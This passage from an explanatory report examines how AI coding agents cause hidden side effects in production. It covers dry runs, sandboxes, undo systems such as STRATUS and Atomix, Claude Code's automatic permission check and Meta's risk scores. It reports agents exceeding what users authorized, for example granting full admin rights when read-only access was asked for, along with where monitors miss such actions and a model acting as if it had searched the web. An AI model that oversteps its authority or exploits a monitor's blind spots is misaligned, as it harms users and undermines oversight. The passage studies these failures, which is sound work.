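That explanation is plausible but incomplete. An agent that keeps the edit may have read it and decided to respect the user's wishes. SWE-Touch penalizes that choice, whereas OpenAI's overwriting test, described in the previous section, penalizes agents for removing a user's work. But deference can't explain the losses from silent edits, because nobody had told the agent that a user made them. More checking wouldn't prevent every failure. Among runs in which the agent acted against the last edit, 28% still failed,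 and successful and failed runs both had a median of one test afterwards.

*SWE-Shift* (2026), a later benchmark that also changes a task while the agent is working, separately records whether the agent made the new observations it needed. This distinguishes agents that didn't make them from agents that did but misjudged what they saw.

At the shop, the same weakness could make a careful check unreliable. Suppose the agent searches the query records in the morning and finds that nobody reads `tax_code`, but at noon a colleague in finance starts a new report that uses it. If the agent drops the column at four without searching again, it is relying on outdated information.

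### Should agents respond to outages first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond to alerts and call an engineer only when they meet something new. Companies currently set their alert thresholds high because a false alarm may wake somebody up. An agent can be interrupted far more often than an engineer, so it could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for the time of week. It would then propose a fix with the evidence attached. Tane is building a product of this kind and offers no measurements.

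Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude is used to diagnose failures in the company's build and test systems. In one case, Claude found that about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running when somebody turned on a feature flag that morning. Problems like this suit an agent well because the cause is a recent change and a wrong diagnosis would not take down a service for customers.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply to Tane, accepts that agents will fix many problems but worries about the incidents they can't fix. Tane expects the agent to recognize such an incident and call somebody. Hochstein expects that it may instead try a repair that makes things worse, then another, and that people will join only after several attempts. They would face a problem that was too hard for the agent, in a system the agent had altered, and they might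 have to fight an agent that was still making changes.

Hochstein argues that a controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that this complexity makes its failures harder for people to understand. Better models may not solve this problem. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague would have tried, but agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways no colleague would.

The two positions disagree more about what agents should be allowed to change than about whether they can investigate. Tane suggests starting with one noisy alert and an agent that can only read the telemetry. For two weeks, the agent posts its analysis before an engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This agent can mislead people but can't make the outage worse. Hochstein's scenario begins when the agent gets permission to act without approval.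 The SRE-Marathon results show that agents, at least with a weaker model, can leave users worse off than if nobody had acted. A two-week trial, or even a year of good results, might not reveal the danger, because it lies in rare incidents and a team would mostly see routine ones.

### Checking live data before a change

Tane also proposes using the same data before a change goes live. An agent would read each proposed change, list ways it could harm production, and check each possible harm against current telemetry. It might ask whether a migration locks a table that customers are writing to, or whether deployment order matters. At the shop, it would search the query records for `tax_code`.

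This would let agents use telemetry to foresee some side effects, but not all. Telemetry helps most when the harm depends on how people use the system now. In the earlier cache example, an agent could use live metrics to work out how much extra load the database would get if somebody emptied the cache at midday. Telemetry is less useful when the change creates a situation that has never occurred. Before Cloudflare's outage, for example, live data would have shown a file well below the proxy's limit.

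The agent also has to think of the question first, and none of the experiments above tested whether it would. SRE-Marathon includes faulty code changes that look reasonable and pass their unit tests, which would suit such a test, but its agents see the alerts only after the changes are live. Showing agents the same changes before deployment, and giving telemetry to only some of the agents, would measure how much live data helps them foresee side effects.

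## How well do dry runs, sandboxes and undo replace sight of the real system?

An agent without live data can still rehearse a change, limit what the change can reach, or keep a way to reverse it. Engineers relied on these methods long before agents existed.

### Dry runs

The best-known dry run for cloud infrastructure is `terraform plan`, Terraform's preview command. According to *terraform plan command*, a manual page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, Terraform first reads the live resources to update its own record, the state. It then compares the written configuration with the state and lists the actions that would make the live resources match the configuration.

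Suppose the shop's agent removes a storage bucket called `exports` from the configuration because no program in the repository uses it. The agent then runs a plan.

| Resource | Configuration | Terraform's record | Live system | What the plan lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exports` bucket | Removed by the agent | Present | Present | Delete the bucket |
| Database connection limit | 100 | 100 | 300 | Change 300 to 100 |
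| Server that finance set up by hand | Absent | Absent | Present | Nothing |

The second row is the on-call engineer's Friday night repair from an earlier example, and the plan shows that applying the files would reverse it. The plan shows this only because Terraform reads the live value first. HashiCorp warns that an option to skip this step can make the plan wrong. With that option, Terraform would compare the 100 in the files with the 100 in its saved state and list no change.

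The first row is also correct, since the bucket would disappear. But an accountant's spreadsheet downloads a file from it every Monday, and Terraform has no record of the spreadsheet because it isn't a cloud resource. A plan can list every change accurately without showing what depends on the changed resources. Even dependents that Terraform manages can be missing from the plan. If an agent uses the `-target` option to preview one resource, Terraform adds whatever that resource depends on, but not what depends on it.

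The finance team's server is missing from the plan because a plan covers only the resources that Terraform manages from the current folder and workspace. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, Terraform uses its state data to match real resources to those in the configuration. When this data was missing, Terraform began to duplicate DataTalks.Club's live infrastructure.

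A plan can also go out of date if a colleague changes the system between the preview and the real run, so the effect may differ from what the agent saw. Saving the plan to a file and applying that file keeps the plan from changing unnoticed. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that a plan may also list updates that never happen, because some values become known only while Terraform applies the changes.

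Dry runs catch errors that simpler checks miss. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote 510 Terraform configurations. A validity check passed 435 of them, but only 318 of those produced a plan, which is Terraform's dry run. Across all the models in the study, most planning failures came from configurations that were incomplete rather than dangerous. In 346 of the 413 failures, a required setting had no value, which a real team would often supply in a separate file.

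A configuration that passes its checks can still fail when someone applies it. Qiu, Kon and colleagues, in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, attribute such failures to a gap between what the code expresses and what the cloud provider requires. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a well-formed configuration that names an outdated machine image, the template for a new virtual machine. CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, can preview an update, but AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that the preview doesn't guarantee the update will succeed. CloudFormation also checks whether a storage bucket is empty before deleting it, but according to AWS's *Validate stack deployments*, it doesn't check for policies that might block the deletion.

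### Sandboxes

Only some tools offer a dry run, but a sandbox can limit every command the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex. On a user's computer, Codex can read files and run commands, but can write only to the current project and temporary folders. It has no network access and must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets, such as passwords, the team has supplied. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work.

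| Default limit | Harm it prevents | What it hides from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | Deleting data through a hosting provider's API | Query records, metrics and everything else in production |
| Writing only to the project and temporary folders | Deleting the user's home folder | Little, because the limit applies only to writing |
| Read-only access to the folder with the project's Git history | Rewriting or destroying that history | Nothing |
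| No secrets after setup (cloud version) | Using a password meant for installation | Anything that requires that password |

The last limit covers only secrets that the team has registered with Codex. A token in an ordinary project file, like the one PocketOS's agent found, would still be there, although the agent couldn't use it without a network connection.

These limits apply to the commands the agent runs, but not to the work it hands over. The shop's agent could write and test its migration in a perfect sandbox without touching anything live. But the sandbox would not reveal the side effect, and the column would disappear later, when a colleague merges the work and the company's deployment system runs the migration with full access to production.

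Tests inside the sandbox may also miss side effects on other services. In the systems that Su and colleagues built, each change keeps the edited repository's code and tests consistent, so local checks pass by design. Downstream services' checks don't run by default.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) shows that a system with a higher benchmark score can fail more often in production. Agents trained a small model to turn questions into database queries. Grok 4.7's system scored 75.8% on Spider, a public benchmark, but 13 of 100 production queries failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's system scored 71.6% and had six failures. A team choosing between them by benchmark score would have picked the one that failed about twice as often. A human engineer's system scored 79.9% on the benchmark and also had six failures.

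Such gaps have several causes. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) reports that its own sandbox differs from production in available tools, outside connections, permissions and system policies. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that benchmarks usually test application code and infrastructure separately. It found that agents working in live repositories wrote code quickly, but changes to both application code and infrastructure were harder to integrate.

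### Staging copies and simulated tools

A staging copy lets the agent act on something closer to production. Some database services offer branches, which are copies that share unchanged data with the original, so an agent can get its own full-size database within seconds and discard it afterwards.

Suppose the shop's staging database has 10,000 customers and production has 2 million. A migration locks the customer table for 2 seconds in staging. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, the lock will last almost 7 minutes in production. An agent testing on a full-size branch would see the long lock but no failed orders, because no customers check out there.

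Permissions often differ too. The size of Cloudflare's oversized file depended on the permissions in force, so a copy with the old permissions would have produced a normal-sized file. A more faithful copy creates other risks. A branch with real customer records is as sensitive as production, and a staging system with working email credentials can send real emails.

OpenAI has a similar problem when it tests unreleased models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rebuilding the exact state of every outside system can be infeasible. But letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. They therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' replies.

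They replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- The original session, so that a repeated command can get the same reply as before.
- A copy of the code from the time of the session. Commands that need no network or other outside state run for real on this copy.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions.
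- Read-only access to network services.

As a test of realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the judge may miss the same things the simulator does. The judge also checked only whether replies were believable. If the shop's agent asks for queries that mention `tax_code`, an empty reply and a reply with one row look equally realistic, and the simulator can determine which is correct only by checking the real records.

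A poor copy can also mislead the people who run the test. In a separate experiment on ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was their largest error on any behavior. If the test environment had matched production perfectly, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

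### Gradual release

A gradual release tests a change in production. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault.

Suppose a fault affects 1 request in 10,000, and the trial handles 5,000 requests. The chance that the fault never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%.

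The trial needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. If the shop handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, the new version receives 5,000 in half a day and 30,000 in three days. After a full release, the fault would hit about 100 requests every day.

The team also has to distinguish the fault from ordinary failures. If 1 request in 1,000 fails anyway, then 900,000 requests will produce about 900 failures, give or take 30. The fault adds 90, which would be hard to mistake for chance, but a 1% trial would need three months to collect that many requests. A distinctive error message would make the fault much faster to find, because the team could count only that message.

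Simulated releases have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of triggering the fault. The shop's billing job runs at two in the morning, so a trial that ends at five in the afternoon will miss the problem no matter how many requests it handles. The shop also can't drop a column for only 1% of its customers, because they all share one database. It would be better to start with a reversible removal, as Meta does when it blocks access to data before deleting it. The agent could rename `tax_code` to `tax_code_old`. The billing job would still fail that night, but the values would survive, and renaming the column back would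 take seconds.

### Actions that an agent can reverse

Several research systems try to make agents' actions reversible in general. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair cloud services in four steps:

1. Two agents with read-only access detect the failure and diagnose it.
2. STRATUS records the current state, and a repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
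3. STRATUS calculates how severe the failure now is, as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last one. The repair agent can then try something else.

STRATUS rejects or replaces destructive commands that it can't reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

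Chen, Pan and colleagues compared three versions on 13 repair problems, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. An agent with undo can try a repair and look at the result instead of having to predict whether it will work. If the repair fails, the agent can reverse the damage before trying again.

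Chen, Pan and colleagues also prove that the severity never rises above its starting level in any state that the other agents can see. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and it doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of their examples, the severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11, and customers would experience that rise. The score also doesn't measure harm that is absent from alerts, service guarantees and machine health. If STRATUS renamed the shop's column at four in the afternoon, the severity wouldn't change, so the new name would stay and STRATUS would finish its work before the billing job failed.

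Some actions cannot be undone, and refusing them all would make an agent much less useful. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays such actions instead. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the bookings go through immediately, because it can cancel them later, but holds the email until the whole task has succeeded. If the car booking fails, Atomix cancels the flight and the hotel and discards the email.

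In one experiment, each tool call in a set of customer service tasks had a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects, compared with 0% to 7% for most other methods. Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the steps did about as well, at 53%. The two methods differed more on emails in the next experiment, which had 500 trials where the task failed or was called off, so no email should have gone out.

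| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running the steps again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails given the wrong label | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but only after programmers had adapted them for email. The last row shows that Atomix depends on somebody labeling each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, and a wrong label disables the protection. Labeling is still a kind of foresight, but people need it once for each tool rather than once for each action.

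*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses similar delays to check a whole task at once. The agent changes files in a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key. Cordon stopped the violation in all 45 risky test tasks, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14. Discarding local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds. Cordon checks each task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, so it would probably miss a dependency that none of these covers.

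Undoing a change also requires knowing what has already happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a change succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. For example, a payment service might charge a customer $1,200 and lose its connection before replying, so the customer pays twice if the agent tries again.

The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could normally complete. Simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request, raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers, but only 3 of the 12 services recognized such keys. The main study used two small open models, though newer commercial models also showed a gap between normal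 performance and recovery.

### What an agent cannot undo

For some effects, the best that an agent or its user can do is to reduce the harm afterwards.

| Effect | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A sent message | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
| A payment | Ask for a refund | Possible fees, and days without the money |
| Data deleted along with its backups | Ask the provider for another copy, which saved PocketOS's data | Permanent loss if there isn't one |
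| Leaked customer data | Warn the customers | Other people have the data |
| A leaked password | Replace it | Whatever somebody did with it in the meantime |

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) considers remedies after the fact weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, classifies both pushing code to a remote repository and fetching a web page as impossible to undo. Instead of relying on undo for these actions, the system limits which repositories and websites the agent can reach.

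Resetting the agent itself is much easier. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that removing the latest part of an agent's context always returns it to its earlier beliefs, while the outside world may be only partly reversible. This mismatch can cause new harm. An agent reset to a point before it issued a refund may issue the refund again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this problem and finds that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover.

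Undo can also destroy other people's work. If the shop's agent drops the column at 4 p.m. and someone rolls the whole database back to that point at 9 a.m. the next day, the shop recovers its tax codes but loses 17 hours of orders. STRATUS reduces this problem by restoring only the resources it changed.

### Isolation also removes information

Many of these protections also hide information from the agent. Without network access, Codex can't delete production data, but it also can't find out who uses that data. When Atomix holds an email, the agent learns only that the email is queued, so it can't find out that the address is wrong. A database branch isolates the agent from the billing job, which protects the job from the agent's mistakes but also keeps the agent from seeing it.

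Letting an agent read more than it can change recovers some of the lost information. The shop could give its agent an account that can search the query records but can't alter the database. It would be safer to keep the customer table out of reach, because an agent that can read personal data can also leak it. Network access can also be partial. *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

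The company should plan access and undo together, as the costs assumed earlier for the shop show. Removing the column is worth 1 unit, and a night without invoices costs 500. The chance of stopping the invoices is 10%, or about 2% if the agent has searched the query records and found nothing. Suppose the agent renames the column instead of dropping it, and that 95% of the time somebody notices the failure and quickly restores the name, which reduces the cost to 5. A failure then costs an average of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 500, or about 30.

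| | Expected harm if the agent drops the column | Expected harm if the agent renames it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't search the query records | 50 | 3 |
| Agent has searched them and found nothing | 10 | 0.6 |

The change is worthwhile only in the bottom right corner, where the expected harm is below 1. The 95% also depends on someone learning from an alert or a colleague in finance that the invoices didn't go out, because nobody will restore the name until then.

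## Do approval checks catch harmful side effects before a change runs?

A person or a program can review an agent's command before it runs and block it. This prevents an unforeseen side effect only if the reviewer notices a danger that the agent missed. Coding tools used to rely mainly on the user, who had to approve each risky command. Claude Code now uses "auto mode" by default, in which a second language model approves or blocks commands instead of the user.

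### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

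| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

(The 137 and 110 follow from the published totals.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

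In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated command prompts, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

The decline over a session is more convincing than the 13.6%, because the testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose. A developer who saw the name of their own database in a prompt would probably read it more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation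 fatigue is real but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

More importantly, the danger was visible in the text of the command, so the experiment tested whether reviewers were paying attention, not whether they could foresee an effect that the text didn't reveal.

### How the automatic check decides

Routine steps such as reading a file skip the check. For other steps, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and it leaves out the output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both also made the check worse at catching overeager actions.

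The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no immediately and errs toward blocking. If the result is to block, the model reviews the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026, with an older checking model than the one in the tester experiment.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
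| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real commands in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent is told the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

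In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not asked the agent to force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

These 52 cases can't show how well the check predicts hidden effects, because they all come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

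### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would count as serious harm. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

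This comparison usefully covers people's own projects, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse.

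Users also chose their own mode. The comparison understates how much the check helps if those who chose auto mode gave their agents longer and riskier tasks, and overstates it if they were more careful. The grading model would probably also miss any harm that appeared outside the session, such as invoices that failed to go out overnight.

### Why a second reviewer can miss the same danger

In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch, which was visible from the request and the command alone.

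The same comparison would reveal nothing at the online shop, because the developer asked the agent to remove `tax_code` if the shop no longer needs it, and the agent's command removes `tax_code`. A good reviewer might ask who else uses the column, but couldn't find the answer in the request or the command. Similarly, a reviewer who read only the PocketOS agent's deletion request couldn't have told whether the volume held test data or live data.

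A reviewer who reads only part of what the agent has read can't learn more about the running system from that material than the agent could. The reviewer may still reason better or have outside knowledge. For example, a colleague from finance could immediately see a reason to stop the shop's migration.

Suppose a check catches 89% of the harmful commands whose danger is visible in the text, and none of those whose danger depends on hidden state. If half of all harmful commands depend on hidden state, the check catches only about 45% of harmful commands overall.

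Anthropic has started to give its check some of the missing state. The command `git reset --hard` discards any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. It does no harm if there are none, but otherwise it can destroy a developer's unfinished work. The command looks the same in both cases, so the check now receives the repository's current status, which lists the changed files, before deciding on such a command. It also looks up whether the destination of a push is public or private.

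The status doesn't show who changed a file, so the check still has to determine whether the agent is discarding its own edits or the developer's. This fix also takes little time because one command shows the relevant state, but no command lists everyone who reads a database column.

### More information, or clearer permission?

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates when it is unclear what the user has permitted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

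*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why checks fail, using the same 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and cleaning up files. The checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the 143 actions that the answer key counted as out of scope. But 132 of those actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any command's output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the key allows it to delete only the user's own files. A reviewer could not have known this rule, though a cautious one could have asked the user.

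Yang and colleagues then gave the recorded actions to nine models, in ten set-ups, and varied what the models could read. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved.

| What the checking model reads | Original request | Request that states the rule |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the commands' output | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about the target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

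Facts about the system helped a lot when models knew the rule, but didn't help overall when they didn't, because knowing that a file belongs to somebody else matters only if the agent may not delete other people's files. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so models that knew the rule still approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. When they could also read the earlier output, which showed whose job it was, they approved 4%.

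A stronger checking model was not a reliable substitute for stating the rule. Codex's check approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its default model and 82 with a stronger one. Even with the rule stated, the check approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorized but only a medium risk.

Stating the rule to the agent worked better than any of the checks. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the rule in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were always correct and complete. The equivalent rule at the shop would be "don't remove columns that finance uses", and whoever wrote it would have to know that finance uses some of the columns.

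### Learning from past incidents

A reviewer that has learned from earlier failures can have information the agent lacks. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of calculating the score.

The older method is a logistic regression, which combines a few measurable features into a probability. These include how many files the change touches, how many changes its author has made before, whether the code belongs to a critical service, and whether the same file or folder was involved in an earlier incident. The newer method uses a language model that reads the change's title, test plan and code. Meta fine-tuned this model on past changes, each labeled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if not. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to the answer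 1.

Abreu and colleagues tested both on changes made after the training period. The table shows the share of incidents that Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes.

| Changes held back | Regression | Language model without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

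Without fine-tuning, the language model did worse than the regression, even though only the model could read the code. Past incidents seem to provide information that the code alone doesn't, perhaps because they partly reveal where the hidden dependencies are. If an earlier change to the shop's customer table had stopped the invoices, a score like this could rate the next change to that table as risky, even though no file mentions the billing job. The score would not identify what might break, and it would be much less useful before the first such incident.

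The score is far better than chance, but most of its warnings are false alarms. The test covered 181,052 changes and 305 incidents. Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 129 incidents and missed 176. It would have delayed about 18,100 changes, or 140 for every incident caught.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results at Amazon Prime Video. The researchers' model uses only features of the change itself, such as code complexity and style violations. It caught 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly whether each change was risky, it caught about as many, but only 14% to 16% of its warnings were correct. Newer models might do better.

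Much of the gap between Amazon's results and Meta's probably comes from differences in testing. Kurup and colleagues had only 149 risky changes, and they didn't split their data by date, so their model could learn from later changes when judging earlier ones. They had not yet tried it on live releases. They also found that measures of complexity predicted incidents much better than the size of the change did, which fits the evidence from the Bun port.

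Neither study covers configuration changes. Meta said in 2025 that it had begun building risk models for them too, but that this work was at an earlier stage.

### From a score to a release decision

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes. During the winter freeze of 2023, Meta held back only 16% of changes (Mockus and Abreu, 2025, *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*). Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous year, with 52% fewer outages. There was no control group, so other improvements may explain part of the drop.

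An engineer who receives a high score also needs to know which code to check. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* describes a version that highlights the two blocks of code that received the most attention from the model. In changes that had caused outages, these blocks covered the responsible lines 54% of the time, and engineers had to read only about a quarter of the changed lines.

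The best evidence that a warning changes what people do comes from a randomized trial at Meta, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half of them, Meta assigned an extra expert reviewer and asked authors who lacked an expert's approval to give a reason before going ahead. Authors in this group abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. Processing took only 0.45% longer. The trial measured risk scores rather than incidents, so it doesn't show that fewer things broke.

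Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment. That result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice, because someone who knows the code and reviews one risky change has a very different task from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes need no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has released more than 331,000 changes. An AI-written change usually qualifies only if its risk score is in the safest half or fifth, depending on its source, and a language model reviewing the code is highly confident that it is safe. Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

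Much of that difference comes from choosing safe changes. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safest half of changes caused only 11.5% of the incidents, so their incident rate was already about one-eighth that of the riskier half. RADAR's other rules narrow the selection further. For example, when Meta's coding agent uses a set of instructions for one type of change, those instructions must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.

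RADAR's reviewing model classifies removing dead code as a safe type of change. Meta's operational logs can show whether anything still uses the code. At a company without such logs, a similar reviewer could easily mistake the removal of `tax_code` for a safe cleanup.

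## Have AI-made changes made services less reliable overall?

Single incidents and benchmarks can't show whether services fail more often now that AI writes so much code, because incident reports leave out the changes that went well and benchmark projects have no customers. Finding out requires data on whole companies or large groups of developers, and the answer depends on what one counts.

### Failures per change, total failures and harm

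Suppose the shop's engineers release 1,000 changes a month and 0.5% of them cause an outage, so the shop has 5 outages a month. If agents help the engineers release 2,000 changes a month and the same share cause outages, the shop has 10. Customers then find the shop less reliable, even though each change is as safe as before.

The expected time lost is the number of changes times the failure rate times the average outage length. The table uses invented numbers.

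| Situation | Changes | Failures per change | Outages | Hours per outage | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Twice as many changes | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Twice as many, each half as risky | 2,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Twice as many, with slower repairs | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The case in the last row could happen if nobody on the team knows the agents' code well enough to repair it quickly. The shop would then be up for about 97.2% of a 30-day month, down from 99.3%.

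At Google, roughly 70% of outages follow a change. If a company with the same mix doubled its changes and the same proportion of them failed, it would have about 70% more outages, not 100% more.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed field study. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers used the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

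The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised the number of pull requests by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the researchers can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in those months.

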